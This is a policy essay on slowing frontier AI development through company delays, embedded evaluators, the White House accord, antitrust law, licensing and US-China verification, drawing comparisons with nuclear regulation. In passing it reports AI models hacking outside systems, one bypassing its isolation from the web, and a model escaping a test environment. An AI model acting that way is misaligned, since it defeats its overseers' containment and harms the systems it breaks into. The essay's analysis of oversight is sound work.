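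Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of what caused the rise.

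Forecasters have estimated how much AI progress would slow under this delay and Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
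| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models during the delay, and the postponed run can then use what they learn. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic continues it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, although the company has described it only as an experiment.

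*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That is less than half the 12 weeks Häggström got by adding up six waiting periods, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one model, so their agreement doesn't make either much more reliable.

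The six-week delay therefore does almost nothing to slow AI down, but it could make the next model safer. A hundred people working for six weeks put in more than 11 person-years of work, and better protection for the weights would be worth having even if AI progressed at the same speed. Outsiders can judge the delay by whether Anthropic shows what it fixed before training began.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

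Embedded evaluators are the closest thing AI has to INPO inspections. Anthropic has begun working with some, and in November OpenAI announced its first group in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR had already tried something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examining several companies' most capable internal models and writing each company a private report. The companies then approved which confidential details METR could publish.

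METR, like INPO, accepts some secrecy in exchange for access. But INPO can borrow inspectors from other utilities, because reactors are much alike and their owners keep few secrets from one another. Anthropic would be unlikely to let an OpenAI engineer spend two weeks watching it train a model, so AI companies need evaluators who don't work for a competitor.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks let supervisors in only because the government requires it. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earn a fraction of that might soon apply to the company they are checking.

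METR partly addresses this problem by accepting no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI's rules for evaluators also cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". These arrangements may reduce the temptation, but they don't give evaluators any power. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't withdraw. INPO had the NRC's backing when it confronted the managers of Peach Bottom, but an evaluator has no regulator with similar powers to turn to if an AI company ignores its warnings.

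### The race to the top and its critics

Amodei expects voluntary measures to spread through what he calls the "race to the top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract recruits, and sometimes customers or good press. He stresses that this does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He adds that the method still works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead.

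The spread of embedded evaluators is the best recent example. Altman promised to accept them the same day Amodei proposed them, and OpenAI named its first group about two months later. But OpenAI had just had the industry's most embarrassing accident, so it had its own reason to invite outsiders in.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and draws its competitors into both. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the safety gained is not worth the speed. If a company can lead on safety from second place, as Amodei concedes, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

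On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Within a week, more than 1,000 people had signed, from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so the signatures don't show agreement on what Anthropic should do. The dropped commitments are the most damaging part of the criticism, because competitors can't rely on a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient.

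In September, Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, so Karpf's broader complaint that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself was too strong even then. Amodei has since proposed mandatory testing as well. Karpf is more convincing when he says that Amodei asks for rules Anthropic already follows, which would burden its competitors more than Anthropic.

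The race to the top also gives companies different incentives from those of INPO's members. A company that wins recruits by being safer than its rivals benefits when a rival looks careless, so it has little reason to help that rival improve in private. A utility gains nothing from a badly run plant in another state and may be harmed by an accident there. AI companies share some of this interest in each other's safety, since an accident at one could bring tighter rules for all of them. But each also faces intense pressure not to slow down on its own, as the 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) pointed out.

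AI companies could copy several parts of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) without waiting for a law. They could report near-misses to a neutral body that removes trade secrets and passes on the lessons. Evaluators could rank the companies' safety practices and show the results to their chief executives and boards. A jointly owned insurer could refuse to cover any company that denied the evaluators access, which would make it harder for companies to go back on a promise to let them in.

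Agreeing on speed is harder. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed safety thresholds that every developer would have to meet before building more capable systems, but the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold would lie or how a company would pass it. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support.

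## What governments can do about the pace

A government can slow all of its country's AI companies at once, so that none loses customers to a domestic rival, but it cannot slow companies abroad. A country that slows down alone may therefore lose its lead, while one that races may have an accident that turns its own voters against AI. This dilemma is mild for rules that delay a company by a few days, such as incident reporting, and severe for limits on the pace of development.

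By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The table lists the main options from weakest to strongest, with each camp's usual view.

| Option | Who can stop a model | Advocates of speed | Advocates of a careful pace | Advocates of a pause |
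| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary accord | The company | Enough, alongside product liability | A start | Far too weak |
| Agreement between companies | The companies jointly | A cartel | Useful, but needs legal protection | Useful if rivals can verify it |
| Mandatory tests and waiting periods | The government, by stepping in | Mostly opposed | Support | Support as a first step |
| Licences | The government, by withholding approval | Would repeat the nuclear mistake | Divided | Support the power to refuse |
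| Ban on superintelligence | Congress, in advance | Opposed | Mostly opposed | Support |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, not only for AI that outperforms people.) The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up:

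- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which hears from all of the above and makes sure that someone fixes the problems they find.

The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. A company could set up all four layers and still train its next model as fast as it liked, so Gan expects the accord to have no effect on the race. The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

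Several of the recommended practices were already in place when the companies' models broke into outside systems. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. The board committee may be the most useful addition, because a committee that heard safety warnings directly could act on them even if executives would not. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

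Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text allows for later laws.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. They can probably agree lawfully on how to test a model, but an agreement on when to stop building one may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, whatever the reasons behind them. The standard example is a deal between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this category because it is, in form, a promise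 by competitors not to make products.

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but its rivals can carry on. If the companies sign a contract to pause together, the risk is high. They could each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would order them all to pause whenever any company's model failed a test. That is easier to defend, but one company's failure would still restrict another's output. Felstead notes that the commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause effective also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

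Safety may not be a defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that price competition would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They say the slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, Stan explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been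 working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the two companies to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He added that the easiest course was for them to agree not to build superintelligence. But a court might find that such an agreement violates antitrust law, so the companies would take a legal risk by following his advice without the exemption he opposes.

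Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that trains fewer models saves a great deal of money, and its customers have no better alternative if its rivals do the same. Felstead opposes a general exemption too. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that orders developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Under such a law, Congress would choose the pace instead of the companies, which also answers much of the cartel charge.

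### Amodei's five principles

In June Amodei wrote that transparency laws and export controls were not enough, although they had seemed to be all that was possible. His November essay went much further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants the law to require of frontier companies:

- They would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
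- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
- They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
- An agency would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei suggests that the speed limit be a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the splitting of atoms in a reactor by absorbing neutrons. The government could lengthen the wait.

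A wait would probably have a modest effect. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60–90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, which would require a much longer wait or additional measures.

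One such measure is the fifth principle. In September Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers to block models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, reports his reason that thresholds reward companies for making models safer rather than only slowing them down. Lifland's group prefers the cap. A regulator can measure computing power, while no agreed test can show that a model's safety has kept up with its abilities. But a cap on research needs close inspection too, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers one day and run experiments the next.

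Sacks would rely on product liability instead of any approval process. From 9 December 2026, European Union rules treat software as a product under strict liability, so a victim does not have to prove carelessness. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone gives companies the wrong incentives. Liability is least useful for a disaster that would cost more than the company owns.

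Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate because they had "seen the consequences of their inaction". In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as an opportunity to pass light rules that deal with the main concerns.

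States can pass AI laws without the president's signature. California has had a law on frontier AI since 2025, and Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Trump has signed an order to curtail state AI laws. A company subject to many different state rules could face something like the open-ended demands that Devanney blames for the cost of reactors, especially if states added requirements after every incident and never removed any.

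### Coordination among democracies

In September, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, with government help where the law prevents this. Nearly all the frontier companies outside China are American, so such an agreement would depend mostly on American law. Allies matter more for hardware, since the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them.

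The Toda Peace Institute objects that a coalition of democracies is too small for risks on the scale Amodei describes. It wants the United Nations to start a process for verifying frontier AI, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks. A UN process would be more legitimate but probably much slower, and only the few countries that can build frontier models have to slow down.

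### Licences like those for reactors

American regulators traditionally required a utility to get a permit before building a reactor and a licence before running it. An AI equivalent would require a company to get approval before training a frontier model and again before releasing it. Amodei's plan comes close to this. Parekh says that the power to block training runs, together with the capability thresholds, amounts to something like a "license to train".

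If the regulator were short of staff, a licensing system would cause delays, because companies have to wait for the regulator's approval. Under a blocking power, companies can go ahead unless the regulator objects, so an overworked agency would miss dangerous models.

Reactor licences last for decades, but companies replace AI models within months. Even the 18-month limit Trump set for decisions on new reactors would be longer than the useful life of many models. Governments might do better to license AI companies rather than each model, with inspectors able to suspend a company's licence.

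Clearer licensing also lowers costs less than reformers might hope. In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence, which let an owner settle most safety questions before building. The two new reactors at Vogtle used one and still cost more than twice the original estimate. Predictable rules help, but they did not make up for the industry's inexperience in construction.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The strongest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason. As the title suggests,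 critics think existing models could already have some of the precursor traits.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Still, his position partly overlaps with that of the bill's sponsors. In November, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority, and Amodei's speed limit aims to prevent its extreme form. Both proposals would have to specify which uses of AI in AI development to restrict. AI companies have used models for years for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data, and a law that prohibited all such help would stop most frontier work.

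### How a country could spend its lead

Trump's main reason for not slowing down is China. According to Basu, he treats American dominance of AI as central to his legacy. He has promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution.

According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States could use that lead to work on safety by pausing until China caught up. The length of the pause would depend on whether China kept its pace.

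| American lead | China keeps its pace | China slows by a quarter | China slows by half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

If China kept its pace, even the longer lead would allow only the low end of the year or two of delay that Amodei wants. Running at half speed instead of stopping would make the lead last twice as long, but the total delay would be the same. With a 12-month lead, American companies would stay ahead for 24 months and make 12 months' worth of progress in that time, a delay of 12 months.

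An American slowdown might also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that the American models available for Chinese companies to steal or distil (use as teachers for their own models) would be less capable than without a slowdown. The size of this effect is unknown. The more China depends on American progress, the more time an American pause would give for safety work.

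A leader may still choose not to use its lead to slow down. A US company that paused alone for a year would fall behind its domestic rivals long before China caught up, so only the government can use the national lead this way. But the government cannot measure that lead accurately, and if China had a strong unreleased model, a year's pause could leave the United States well behind.

If safety research is more useful with more capable models, governments will always have a reason to postpone the pause. A government that waits for the best moment to use its lead to pause might find that China has already caught up. Officials who hope for a decisive military advantage will also want a longer lead, and may regard giving up any of it as reckless.

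Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. But the negotiations would use up the American lead. China could gain by talking for a year, unless it feared the technology enough to want a quick agreement.

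### Chips, Beijing and the hotline

Amodei would address the danger of losing ground by slowing China as well. He would tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres, protect model weights from theft and crack down on distillation. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills on chip controls. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor the United States could control. Anthropic also argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it.

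Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it benefits from these controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has the opposite interest, and Huang has opposed Amodei on China throughout 2026. The case for controls is still fairly strong because they are one of the few ways to gain time for safety work without giving up the lead, although they also make cooperation harder.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, supports keeping AI under human control and testing systems according to their risk. It opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to obstruct other countries' AI development, which plainly includes American chip controls. Beijing officially accepts part of what Amodei wants from an agreement but rejects the measures he would combine with it. It would also have reason to refuse a freeze at current levels, since that would make the American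 lead permanent. Relaxing some chip controls in return for inspections might be a more attractive offer.

The United States and China have taken one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced it with the Chinese state visit in September, and Amodei welcomes it in a footnote. The hotline does not slow AI development, but Chernobyl shows why it could matter. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the accident for two days, until workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires early notification of nuclear accidents. The AI hotline was announced before any comparable disaster, but it will be useful only if companies tell their governments what happened and the governments pass it on.

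### Could anyone verify a slowdown?

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, because the world lacks them. Inspectors would have to find out how much computing power each country has and what its companies are doing with it.

Governments can check the amount of computing power relatively easily because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and a large data centre needs so much electricity that it is hard to hide. In this respect chips resemble uranium, which international inspectors track from one plant to the next. A trained model is much harder to control because anyone with access can copy it onto a disk.

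Finding out how companies use their chips requires people or monitoring equipment inside the data centres. A ban on very large training runs would be the easiest limit to verify, since such a run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks. Amodei's waiting period would be harder to verify, because an outsider cannot tell whether researchers are using a new model to write code. Embedded evaluators could check this at a company that cooperated, but China and the United States are unlikely to admit each other's evaluators to their companies.

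Inspectors can check compliance without seeing everything. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors confirm how chips were connected or how much power they drew without seeing the model. Such methods would need testing first, and even if they worked, researchers could still make progress with small experiments that inspectors would not notice.

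A country with a lead can also accept imperfect verification. If it is a year ahead and inspectors would detect cheating within three months, it would lose at most about a quarter of its lead before responding. If two countries are level, three months of undetected cheating could put the cheater ahead.

### Should governments write the rules before an accident?

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers who haven't prepared will later turn to a flawed version. CNAS similarly recommends light oversight now to avoid harsh rules after a disaster. The accord is already partly reactive, since its line about models that hack into other systems followed a series of incidents in which models had done so.

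The nuclear record only partly supports the lesson that governments should write rules before an accident. Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957, before any serious American reactor accident, and its basic design has lasted. But rules written calmly in advance can still be expensive and open-ended. The ALARA requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", the 1972 rule about a sudden break in a large pipe, and much of the backfitting that Devanney criticises all came before Three Mile Island.

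Governments can also make the mistake of preparing for the wrong accident. Regulators in the 1970s concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small valve that stuck open. The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and improved its sharing of near-misses only after that accident. Both were good changes, but few people had pressed for them beforehand.

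Rules adopted late should cost less for AI than they did for reactors. In 1979 utilities had dozens of half-built plants to alter. An AI company can apply a new rule to its next model, a few months later. The case for acting early therefore rests mainly on accidents too large to learn from, and on the risk that frightened politicians would write bad laws.

Governments can prepare without guessing every danger. They can require companies to report incidents now, train government staff to test AI systems, and draft emergency powers that expire after a fixed period unless Congress renews them. An expiry date would help keep emergency rules from becoming permanent by default, because someone would have to defend each rule again once the panic was over.

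### When the accident happens in another country

Germany and Italy closed their reactors after accidents abroad, while France and South Korea kept building. An industry can therefore lose public support because of a mistake none of its own companies made, especially where opponents are organised and voters or politicians can act quickly.

An accident with a Chinese model could have the same effect on AI in the United States, particularly if the model resembled American ones or Americans were among the victims. It could also have the opposite effect, because American companies might argue that the accident proved the need to stay ahead. The American nuclear industry could not make that argument after Chernobyl, since Soviet reactors did not threaten the American electricity business. Both opponents and supporters of AI could use the accident to argue their case, so the response is hard to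 predict.

Each country still has a reason to want its rival's AI to be safe. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which first met in Moscow in May 1989. Its members inspect one another's plants and exchange reports of accidents and near-misses, much as INPO's members do, and they could do this without revealing anything about nuclear weapons.

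In the same way, American and Chinese companies could share some safety knowledge, such as how a model escaped a test environment and what would have stopped it. Better alignment methods are harder to share, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful as a product and as a weapon.
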